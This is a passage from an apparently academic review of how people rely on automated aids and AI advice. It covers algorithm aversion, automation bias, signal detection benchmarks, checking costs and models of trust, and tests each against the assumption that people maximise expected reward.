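Another way to test whether people choose by expected reward is to measure how much better they would do if they relied on automation differently. In many experiments, people could have earned more money or made fewer mistakes by using automation more, less or on different occasions. If people rely on machines to gain a reward, either they are bad at choosing when to do so or they want something besides money and accuracy.

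### Rejecting a better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as a business school's admissions officer. Participants forecast each former student's success, as a percentile of the class, from information such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. In the first stage, some participants made 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some saw the model's forecasts and the true results, and some did both. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

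The model's forecasts were wrong by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them. The same general effect appeared in two further studies, in which 410 and 1,036 people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. People's errors in this task were nearly twice as large as the model's. The effect also appeared when 354 people chose between the model and another participant.

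Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, because people had expected too much of it. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked only 6 perfectly. They also overestimated themselves, expecting to get 17 right when people actually got about 2. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing human errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

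People's beliefs about accuracy do not fully explain whether they choose the model or the human. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human, whereas noisy rationality with accuracy as the reward predicts an even split. In the larger airline study, among people who thought the model was more likely to be perfect than they were, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

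Participants had to make their own forecasts whichever option they chose, so choosing the model would not have saved them any work. However, the average loss in the admissions study was only 40 cents over ten forecasts, so a mild preference for being paid for one's own judgement would be enough to make choosing it worthwhile.

### Preferring algorithms but using them too little

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite preference. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The true weight was 164 pounds. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. They measured the weight on advice:

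weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who changes an estimate from 143 to 153 after hearing advice of 163 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, because they moved halfway towards it. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The corresponding weights were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of song rankings, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predictions of romantic attraction. The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the attraction results, and the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

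The two papers are compatible because Logg and colleagues did not show participants how accurate the algorithm had been. When they repeated the airline task without any performance information, 88% of people chose the model over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves. Many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also favoured the model until they saw it make mistakes.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still underuse it. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 participants that the advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. If everyone is about equally accurate and errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5 for one person's advice and 314/315, or nearly 1, for the average of 314 estimates. Participants gave a weight of 0.24 to the person's advice and 0.34 to the algorithm's.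 They relied more on the algorithm, but fell much further short of the best weight for it.

Expertise didn't help in another of their experiments, where 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. With advice from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of 301 members of the public. But this comparison rests on only three events, and for one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to something that happened.

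### Following wrong prompts

The classic experiments on over-reliance used simulated flights. In one of them, half of the 80 students had an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics*, 2000). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, report that the students without the aid performed better than those with a very reliable but imperfect one.

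People who follow an automated aid can miss a problem because the aid did not point it out (an omission error), or follow a wrong recommendation that other instruments contradict (a commission error). The study *Automation* presented the same events with and without an aid, and concluded that having the aid caused the omission errors. But the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it did not fail.

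Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails. Suppose a pilot handles 90% of problems correctly without the aid, 95% when it works, and 60% when it fails. She gains 5 percentage points when it works and loses 30 when it fails, so the aid helps overall if it fails on fewer than one problem in seven. An experiment with more frequent failures would show a loss, even if the same pilot would benefit from the aid in ordinary use.

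Still, the students with the aid could have ignored it and flown like the others. They performed worse than they could have, which was a mistake unless the aid gave them something else they wanted, such as less work.

### What an ideal team could achieve

Signal detection theory, which models how people distinguish a signal from noise, provides a benchmark for how well people could have done by combining their own judgement with an aid's. Comparing people with and without the aid does not show this.

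Suppose half of all parcels contain contraband. A customs officer looks at an image of each parcel, forms an impression of how suspicious it is, and marks the parcel as suspect if that impression exceeds a threshold. Her sensitivity is the difference between the average impressions from contraband and innocent parcels, measured in standard deviations. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, an officer with a sensitivity of 1.5 is right 77% of the time, and software with a sensitivity of 2.0 is right 84% of the time.

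If their errors are independent, the best way to combine the two impressions is to multiply each by its sensitivity and add the results. The average sums for contraband and innocent parcels then differ by 1.5² + 2.0² = 6.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. The team's sensitivity is therefore 6.25/2.5 = 2.5. In general, the team's sensitivity is the square root of the sum of the squared individual sensitivities.

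This calculation requires software that shows a suspicion rating for each parcel. If it only marks parcels as suspect or clear, the officer can still adjust her threshold, accepting weaker evidence of contraband for parcels marked suspect and requiring stronger evidence for those marked clear. Robinson and Sorkin proposed this strategy as a model of human behaviour, called the contingent criterion model. The table shows what several strategies would achieve.

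| How the officer uses the software | Sensitivity | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1.50 | 77.3% |
| Follows it on half the parcels, chosen at random | 1.74 | 80.7% |
| Moves her threshold a quarter of the best distance | 1.84 | 82.2% |
| Always follows it | 2.00 | 84.1% |
| Moves her threshold half the best distance | 2.09 | 85.2% |
| Moves her threshold the best distance | 2.27 | 87.2% |
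| Combines both impressions ideally | 2.50 | 89.4% |

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people's performance with models of this kind. People did about equally well whether the aid gave graded or yes-or-no judgements, although graded judgements contain more information. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* describes aided decisions as often well short of the ideal, and *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated this inefficiency with simulated security images. Some research suggests that people move their threshold in the direction the aid indicates, but not far enough. The table shows that an officer who moves her threshold only a quarter of the way would do better to follow the software every time.

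*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports near-ideal performance with an aid close to chance and very inefficient performance with a reliable aid. This does not mean that people are better at judging poor aids, because they can ignore a poor aid and still perform close to the ideal. If our officer ignored an aid that was right 60% of the time, her sensitivity would be 95% of the ideal, compared with only 39% if the aid were right 96% of the time. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a thesis that tested aids with reliabilities of 60, 85 and 96%, explains its own results this way.

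The benchmark may also be too demanding. If the officer and the software tend to misjudge the same objects, combining their judgements helps less. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the ideal sensitivity falls from 2.5 to 2.2. Even an officer who wants to maximise accuracy can reach the ideal only if she knows how good she and the software each are. Shared errors and wrong beliefs could therefore explain some of the shortfall even if officers are pursuing reward.

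### Relying too often, or on the wrong advice

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual practice of counting how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice mixes two problems. People may follow advice too often, or about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions.

They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own. They exclude cases of agreement because the final decision would not show whom she followed. They then calculate how well a rational decision maker would do with the same information, and how well that decision maker would do if required to follow the AI as often as the person did.

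Suppose the officer disagrees with the software about 100 parcels. The software is correct on 90% of the 50 parcels that contain only clothes and 30% of the 50 that contain electronics. The officer is correct on all the parcels the software gets wrong. She follows the software on 40 of the clothing parcels and 20 of the electronics parcels.

| Policy | Times she follows the software | Correct decisions |
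|---|---|---|
| Always decide alone | 0 | 40 |
| Always follow the software | 100 | 60 |
| What she does | 60 | 64 |
| Best policy that follows it 60 times | 60 | 76 |
| Best policy | 50 | 80 |

Guo and colleagues divide losses by the possible gain from combining the two sources, which here is 80 − 60 = 20 correct decisions. Following the software 60 times instead of 50 results in at least 4 fewer correct decisions, a reliance loss of 4/20 = 0.2. Following it on the wrong parcels results in another 12 fewer, a discrimination loss of 12/20 = 0.6. She over-relies on the software, but most of her loss comes from not recognizing which parcels it is better at than she is.

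She accepts wrong advice 18 times and rejects right advice 18 times, so by the usual counts she appears to over-rely and under-rely equally. Even the best policy accepts wrong advice 5 times and rejects right advice 15 times.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and others, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. People followed the AI more often than they should have, but the resulting loss was small, and most of their total loss was discrimination loss. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision maker would have gained little from their opinions. In an earlier rearrest experiment by Fogliato and others, making a prediction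 before seeing the AI's was associated with a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

The reported discrimination losses may be too large. When nearly every case is unique, the main method treats the rational decision maker as if she knew in advance who would be right about each one. Guo and colleagues call this an upper bound and say their conclusions also held when they grouped similar cases. But even a fair benchmark assumes the person can extract all the useful information from a case, which the officer may be unable to do.

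A discrimination loss alone is therefore weak evidence against reward maximisation. A reliance loss is stronger evidence, because people might be able to correct it just by following the AI more or less often. But someone who maximises reward can also show a reliance loss if they are wrong about the AI's accuracy, or if their reward includes more than accuracy.

Researchers have not settled on a single measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured it and found three views of what it means. The participants in 20 of these experiments were not experts. Efforts to improve appropriate reliance succeeded in seven studies, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six.

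### The cost of checking

Checking advice takes time and concentration. If a person's reward includes this effort, accepting some wrong advice may be the best she can do.

Suppose that an AI is wrong with probability e, a correct answer is worth b, and checking always reveals the correct answer at a cost of c. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked earns (1 − e)·b on average, while checking earns b − c. Checking is worthwhile only if

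e·b > c

The benefit of checking is the chance that the AI is wrong times the value of correcting it. If the AI is right 80% of the time and a correct answer is worth 50 cents, the benefit is 10 cents. Someone who values her time at 20 cents a minute should therefore spend no more than 30 seconds checking. If checking takes longer than that, she should accept every answer, even though 20% of them are wrong. An observer who left effort out of the reward might conclude that she didn't care about accuracy or that she trusted the AI too much.

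*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this account in five studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy, and participants in some conditions also saw the route it had supposedly taken. When the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall. The researchers defined over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

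The experiments first varied the effort needed to solve the maze. Without explanations, people over-relied on the AI more in 25-by-25-square mazes than in 10-by-10 mazes. Highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference for these two sizes but reduced over-reliance in 50-by-50 mazes, where working alone was hardest. Written directions such as "left, up, right", which are much harder to check, led to more over-reliance than highlighting. When the AI's route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

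These results fit the account in which people weigh the effort of checking, but a simpler explanation is that mistakes became easier to see. A blue line would reduce over-reliance for this reason even among people who always tried equally hard. Easier mazes and clearer explanations change both what people can notice and what they choose to do.

Changing the payment avoids this problem, because money does not make the wall easier to see. In the fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. They over-relied less when the bonus was higher (coefficient 0.93, 95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). If this coefficient is in log-odds, as the size of the estimates for the blue line suggests, the higher bonus reduced the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of about 2.5.

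This is good evidence that some over-reliance is a response to incentives, but weaker evidence that people balance costs and benefits correctly. At 80% accuracy, raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents raises the benefit of checking from 0.2 cents to 10 cents. Many rules predict more checking after such a large increase, including simply trying harder when more money is at stake.

In the fifth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much people would pay to avoid effort. 76 participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and solving it for fewer credits with an explanation as well. The offer for the option with an explanation fell when they accepted it and rose when they refused, so it moved towards the amount at which they were indifferent. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlighting in medium mazes than in easy ones, and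 about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. People were generally willing to give up more pay for the explanations that reduced over-reliance.

One result fits the account less well. People who say they enjoy hard thinking should mind the effort of checking less, so explanations should make less difference to them. The researchers predicted this for the large mazes but did not find it. They suggest that these mazes may have been too hard for almost everyone.

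Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also link over-reliance on language models to limited time and mental capacity. However, they call it typically unintentional, while Vasconcelos and colleagues call it a strategic choice. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that people may weigh the costs and benefits subconsciously. A reward model depends on whether people's behaviour changes when those costs and benefits do.

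The effort of checking also cannot explain everything that looks like carelessness. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a court brief containing six citations that a language model had invented. Looking up six cases is easy, and lawyers have a lot to lose from filing false ones, so effort is a poor explanation if they thought the model might be wrong. If they thought it was reliable, their estimate of e was close to zero, and checking would have seemed pointless however high the stakes were. Their mistake would then be the belief that the model was reliable.

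### Could the reply ever be wrong?

Saving effort can explain over-reliance, but not the under-reliance in the experiments on forecasts and advice. The admissions forecasters had to make their own forecasts anyway. Logg and colleagues' participants had already read the advice, and typing the algorithm's number would have been no harder than typing another. In the signal detection tasks, participants would have needed less effort to follow a good aid every time than to combine its judgement with their own.

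One plausible way to defend reward maximisation is to add a second term to the reward, for the satisfaction of using one's own judgement. However, a model with both this term and a reward for avoiding effort can fit any rate of reliance after the fact, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence for the model.

The theory becomes testable if researchers fix the reward before they look at new behaviour. They could measure how much pay each person gives up to avoid checking, as in the fifth maze study, and use that amount as c to predict how often that person will check at several bonus levels. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran the two studies with different people and compared only the direction of the results.

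The formula also predicts that only the product of e and b matters, so an AI that is wrong 40% of the time with a 50-cent bonus should lead to as much checking as one that is wrong 20% of the time with a $1 bonus. If people respond strongly to the bonus but hardly at all to the error rate, no single cost of checking will fit both results. The maze studies kept the AI's accuracy nearly constant, so they cannot test this prediction.

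Other experiments that changed the incentives give mixed results. The rearrest study by Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues doubled the payment for one kind of correct prediction, with no detectable effect. This is harder to explain with the theory than a failure to check, because participants could have responded just by predicting the better-paid outcome more often. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, but their performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there, which is odd if they had decided that looking was not worth the effort.

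Dietvorst and colleagues also varied the payment in a study of 206 people who had seen both their own forecasts and the model's. One group earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth, another earned $1 for each within 20, and a third was paid according to average error. Over ten forecasts, the model was worth about 68 cents more than the participants' own forecasts under the first rule, about $1 more under the second (assuming roughly normal errors), and $1.50 more under the third. People who knew these figures and chose for money should have chosen the model least often under the 5-percentile rule. The participants instead chose it least often under the 20-percentile rule, although the difference between these two groups was not quite significant (p = 0.059).

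The participants' ratings suggest why. People paid under the 20-percentile rule had more confidence in their own forecasts (3.20 on a five-point scale, against 2.67 in the other groups), but about the same confidence in the model's. The easier target apparently made them think they forecast better, so the payment rule changed their beliefs as well as their rewards. Researchers who vary payoffs to infer a reward usually assume that beliefs stay the same. In this study, an observer who made that assumption could have mistaken people's greater confidence in their own judgement for a stronger preference for using it.

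## Reliance shaped by habit, inattention and feeling

Some researchers doubt that people weigh outcomes at all when they rely on a machine. On their accounts, an operator accepts a wrong reading because she was looking elsewhere, because she always accepts, or because she feels confident in the machine. Defenders of the reward model can reply that attention takes effort, which the reward can include, that a habit is a policy learned earlier, and that a feeling is part of the state. These replies are easy to formulate, but some only restate the finding in the model's terms.

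### Complacency and attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency, which is poor monitoring of automation, and automation bias, which leads to errors of omission and commission like those in the simulated flights. Researchers had usually treated the two problems separately, but the review concluded that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

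Operators could be learning from reward even though practice does not reduce their complacency. People learn from mistakes only if they notice them, and a complacent operator misses most of them. If automation fails once in 200 readings and she checks one reading in ten, she catches a failure about once in 2,000 readings. Practice would also change nothing if rarely checking the automation were already the best use of her time.

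The economic theory of rational inattention holds that people divide limited attention optimally, weighing what they would learn against the effort of learning it, as *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) explains. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) applies the theory to people who get AI advice before deciding how much to investigate for themselves. Work on rational inattention usually measures information with Shannon entropy, which expresses how uncertain someone is.

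Suppose the customs officer sees the software's marking and can then study the image as closely as she likes, with effort proportional to the entropy she removes. Let e be the chance that the marking is wrong, and let κ be the value of a correct decision divided by the effort of removing one unit of entropy. If e is below 1/(1 + exp(κ)), she does best to accept every marking without looking. If e is between that level and one half, she should look just closely enough that a share 1/(1 + exp(κ)) of the markings she accepts are wrong. The table shows how many of the wrong markings she then accepts.

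| Software's error rate | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48% | 19% | 3% |
| 20% | 100% | 53% | 7% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 16% |

An officer with κ = 2 catches nearly half the errors of software that is wrong 20% of the time. If extra work doubles the effort attention takes, κ halves to 1 and the officer stops looking altogether. This matches Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about competing tasks. The match alone is weak evidence, because the model could fit almost any amount of neglect by adjusting that effort.

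The theory does make a new prediction about changes in reliability. At κ = 2, 12% of the markings the officer accepts should be wrong whether the software errs 15, 20 or 40% of the time, because she looks harder at worse software. If she followed a fixed routine of equal scrutiny, the share would rise from 12% at an error rate of 20% to 27% at 40%. An experimenter could estimate κ at one error rate and test the prediction at another.

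*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) weakly suggests that attention may not depend on how reliable automation is. The researchers expected people's minds to wander more when automation was more reliable, but found no such relationship among 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. A study this small could easily miss an effect, and people whose minds wander may still check the automation when it matters.

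To test these ideas, researchers have to record checking separately from accepting. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) models people who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and verify its answer. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) accounts for limited attention when inferring people's biases from their behaviour.

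### Beliefs that seem not to move

Inertia is another possible explanation, distinct from inattention. People may notice whether the automation was right and still not change their minds. *The Belief Update Gate* reanalyses the experiment in which people moved their beliefs about an AI only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. The 240 participants did ten trials each of grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On each trial they saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

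The rating did not change on 67.3% of the 7,200 trials. The slope relating actual to required changes was 0.494 over all trials, but 0.949 over trials on which the rating changed. The overall slope therefore combines many unchanged ratings with a smaller number that changed by about the required amount. This does not show that people are good Bayesian learners whenever they update, because excluding the unchanged ratings would raise the slope in any case.

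The officer's belief can also change while the slider stays still. Suppose she starts with an estimate of 0.80 that carries the weight of ten earlier parcels, updates it by Bayes' rule, and moves the slider only when it differs from her estimate by at least 0.05. After one, two and three successes her estimate is 0.818, 0.833 and 0.846, and the slider stays at 0.80. After the fourth success her estimate is 0.857, and she moves the slider there. If the first parcel had been an error instead, her estimate would have dropped to 0.727 and she would have moved the slider at once. *The Belief Update Gate* includes a model of this kind among its 18 candidates, and warns that the data cannot separate real inertia from rounding or small changes that people don't bother to report.

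A defender of the reward model could say that moving the slider takes effort. If an inaccurate slider reduces the officer's reward by *a* times the squared error, and the effort of moving it is equivalent to losing *c*, she should move it when the error exceeds √(*c*/*a*). Paying her four times as much for accuracy should then halve this threshold. The existing data are consistent with part of this account, since ratings were more likely to change when the outcome was further from the stated belief (odds ratio 3.79).

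The people who never moved the slider in 30 trials are harder to explain. The outcomes they saw were about as surprising as everyone else's: the average gap between belief and outcome was 0.443 for them and 0.446 for the others. By the end of a task, their ratings were off by an average of 0.295, compared with 0.211 for the others. Explaining their behaviour by a very high cost of moving the slider is circular unless someone measures that cost independently.

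Ten trials also can't reliably show how a person learns. A model with no updating fitted best for 35.5% of the 656 sequences the researchers could classify, and a model with different learning rates for good and bad news fitted best for 26.1%. When the researchers simulated data from these two models, their method identified the correct model only 60% and 40% of the time, respectively.

### Repeating the last choice

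The study of belief ratings does not establish inertia in reliance. Ratings changed on 30% of trials where people used the AI and 33% of trials where they did not. There is less evidence about habit in reliance itself. Lee and Moray's equation has a term for previous use, and Gao and Lee's threshold also keeps operators in the same mode. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants exposed to using AI earlier in the experiment used it more than those who had worked independently. Some gave reasons that the researchers classed as general inertia, but saving time was a much more prominent reason. Participants may also have learned from this exposure how fast the AI was, in which case they were learning from reward.

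A choice model can include habit by adding a bonus for repeating the last action. With κ = 5 and a reward gap of 0.2, the officer's log-odds of following the software are 1. Suppose habit raises them by 1 if she followed it last time and lowers them by 1 if she did not. She then follows it 88% of the time after following it and 50% after deciding alone, or 81% overall. An observer who left out the habit would infer a gap of 0.29 instead of 0.2.

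Mathematically, this bonus is a reward, and the model only needs to include the last action in the state. The bonus might represent the trouble of switching. Another kind of habit would bypass reward. The officer would repeat her last action on 38% of parcels and choose by noisy rationality on the rest. If she followed the software on 81% of the parcels where she chose, the rates would again be 88% and 50%.

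Raising the pay for correct decisions fivefold would show whether she has a switching cost or a habit that bypasses reward. If she has a switching cost, she should follow the software 98% of the time even after deciding alone, because the cost is now small compared with the pay. If she has a habit that bypasses reward, the figure should rise only to 62%. The experimenter would have to choose at random which mode she used beforehand, because a person who simply likes the software will also follow it repeatedly.

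Habits can also be policies that people learned elsewhere. An officer who spent years with excellent software may accept markings from a poor program because accepting them worked well before. If habits form this way, they should differ with people's histories and fade as people experience the new program's results. But an observer who doesn't know a person's history could explain any behaviour by inventing a suitable past.

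### Hidden states of trust

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested a model based on feeling against one based on costs and benefits. They gave 245 people seven facts about a person, such as age and occupation, along with an AI's recommendation, and had them judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right on 15 of each participant's 20 cases, and participants learned the right answer after every case. A correct decision earned 10 points, and a wrong one lost 5 points in one group and 20 in the other. Forty points were worth 10 cents.

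In the model based on feeling, each person is in one of three hidden trust states. The chance of accepting the AI's recommendation depends on the state, the current case, the penalty, and how the previous decision turned out. The case, the penalty and the previous outcome also affect how the person moves between states, and demographic details affect the starting state.

In the cost-benefit model, people estimate the AI's accuracy, ĉ, from its record, giving recent cases more weight. The model allows them to distort this probability, and they then choose by noisy rationality. Without distortion, the expected reward of accepting exceeds that of rejecting by

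(1 + λ)(2ĉ − 1)

where λ is the penalty divided by the reward for a correct answer. If ĉ is 0.75, the difference is 0.75 with the small penalty and 1.5 with the large one.

Li and colleagues fitted each model to four fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups. The hidden-state model predicted individual decisions best, by a measure that gives acceptances and rejections equal weight. It beat three general-purpose machine-learning methods, the cost-benefit model and an explicit equation for trust.

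The victory over the cost-benefit model is weak evidence about the role of feeling, because that model uses only the AI's record and the size of the penalty. It ignores the individual case, so it predicts the same chance of acceptance for a surgeon's profile as for a cashier's. Suppose the officer's software is right on 90% of clothing parcels and 50% of electronics parcels, while she is right on 50% of the clothing and 90% of the electronics. At κ = 5 she follows the software on 88% of the clothing and 12% of the electronics. A model that uses only the software's overall accuracy of 70% would always predict that she follows it, and would be right half the time if the two kinds are equally common. A model that uses the contents and labels her "trusting" or "wary" would be right 88% of the time, even though she chose by expected reward throughout.

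Differences in information do not fully explain the hidden-state model's advantage, however. The machine-learning methods had the same case details, demographics and feedback, and still did worse. One of them, a neural network called an LSTM, also has a memory, but 4,900 decisions may have been too few to train it. This is reasonable evidence that something persistent in a person affects whether they accept advice.

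It is less clear whether this something is trust, or a feeling at all. Li and colleagues did not ask participants about trust. They labelled the states low, medium and high by how often people in them accepted the AI's advice. Some of the transitions are also odd if the states represent trust. People in the low state were 23 percentage points less likely to move up to the medium state after accepting advice that proved right than after accepting advice that proved wrong. People in the low state accept less advice, so this estimate may rest on few cases. The state can also change with the current profile, so it may partly reflect whether the person finds that profile difficult.

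Giving each state its own reward for accepting turns this into a reward model, but as with the trust ratings, such a reward adds nothing because it would fit any percentage. A stronger reply is that the hidden state is a belief about the AI's accuracy, in which case a person's state should also predict how much she would bet on the AI's next answer. If the state is instead a feeling that affects acceptance without changing belief, unrelated good news might make her more likely to accept the AI's answer without changing her bet.

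### Thresholds at the wheel

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, measured three such states by asking drivers to rate their trust in the automation, the risk of an accident and their mental workload. The sixteen drivers followed a route in a simulated car that could steer and control its own speed, and they could switch this automation on and off. They gave their ratings at some of the intersections. The automation never failed, but the drivers did not know this. Construction zones made the driving harder.

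Each state x follows the same simple rule:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·d(k) + c

where k counts seconds and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The three states have nine coefficients in total, and three thresholds bring the number of parameters to 12. The driver uses the automation if trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold. Any one of these is enough.

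Fitted to each driver separately, the model predicted the right mode more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16. For three of these 13, none of the states ever crossed a threshold, so the model predicted a single mode throughout. It was right 90% of the time for one and 100% for the other two, who evidently never switched. Jeevanandam and Jain do not compare the model with a rule that always predicts a driver's usual mode. For seven drivers the model had described well, they also refitted it to the first half of the drive and used it to predict the second half. Accuracy was above 80% for four drivers and 67%, 41% and 36% for the other three.

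Thresholds are consistent with reward maximisation. Suppose a driver likes the rest that automation gives her but fears that it makes an accident more likely. She should use it as long as the added risk times the loss from an accident is less than the value of the rest. This sets a threshold for added risk, which should halve if the loss from an accident doubles. In the 12-parameter model, by contrast, each person's thresholds are constant. The experiment could not test this difference because every driver had the same incentive, a promised $5 for a trip without accidents or violations.

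Because of the word "or", the rule also leads to a more distinctive prediction, that a driver whose trust is just above its threshold will keep the automation on even if she thinks an accident is certain. A driver who weighs outcomes would turn it off if the risk were large enough to outweigh her trust. To test this, researchers should ask drivers how risky automated driving seems compared with manual driving. Jeevanandam and Jain asked only about the current risk of an accident, which could be high in both modes.

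### Choosing an adviser for its reasons

People may also care about how an adviser reasons, apart from what it recommends. This would fit the objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people act for reasons that assigning a number to each outcome does not capture. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants favoured the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose the adviser that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time.

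This could still be a way of seeking reward. Advice to do what someone would do anyway cannot improve their decision, but a good argument for the other side might. If so, advice should be less useful to people who lean strongly one way. Consistent with this, in an exploratory analysis, refusals to consult any adviser about a new task rose from 5% in the third of participants with the weakest value priorities to 17% in the third with the strongest. But people with strong priorities may also have other reasons to keep AI out of personal matters.

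The results do not show that an adviser's decisions matter most when it acts on the person's behalf, as we would expect if only outcomes mattered. The adviser that matched both the person's values and their decision led the one that matched only their values by 6.7 percentage points for consulting, 8.9 for drafting a message and 1.6 for acting, and none of these leads was statistically significant. Across the same six situations, participants refused to consult an AI 12% of the time and refused to let it act 38% of the time. One could add a reward for staying in control to the model, and test it by predicting how many people would let the AI act if they could cancel its action. All the choices were hypothetical, so they show only what people say they would do.

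### When a rival model predicts better

If another model predicts behaviour better than a particular reward model, that is evidence against that reward model. It cannot refute reward maximisation in general, because someone defending the theory can add enough states and penalties to match any other model's predictions, although the theory then no longer rules anything out.

A fairer comparison would give both models the same information and memory, so that they differed only in whether payoffs enter through expected reward. Researchers would fit both models under one set of payoffs and test them under another. Li and colleagues' two penalty groups would allow a small version of this test. According to their cost-benefit rule, the larger penalty doubles the log-odds of accepting for any given estimate of the AI's accuracy, so someone who accepts 68% of recommendations under the small penalty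 should accept 82% under the large one. The hidden-state model, if fitted only to the small-penalty group, would have no basis for predicting the effect of a larger penalty, because the penalty would not vary in its data.

If acceptance did not rise as predicted, that version of the reward model would be wrong. An alternative explanation could be that participants with more to lose studied the profiles more carefully and relied more on their own judgement. This explanation would be legitimate if their response times and their accuracy without the AI had also risen.
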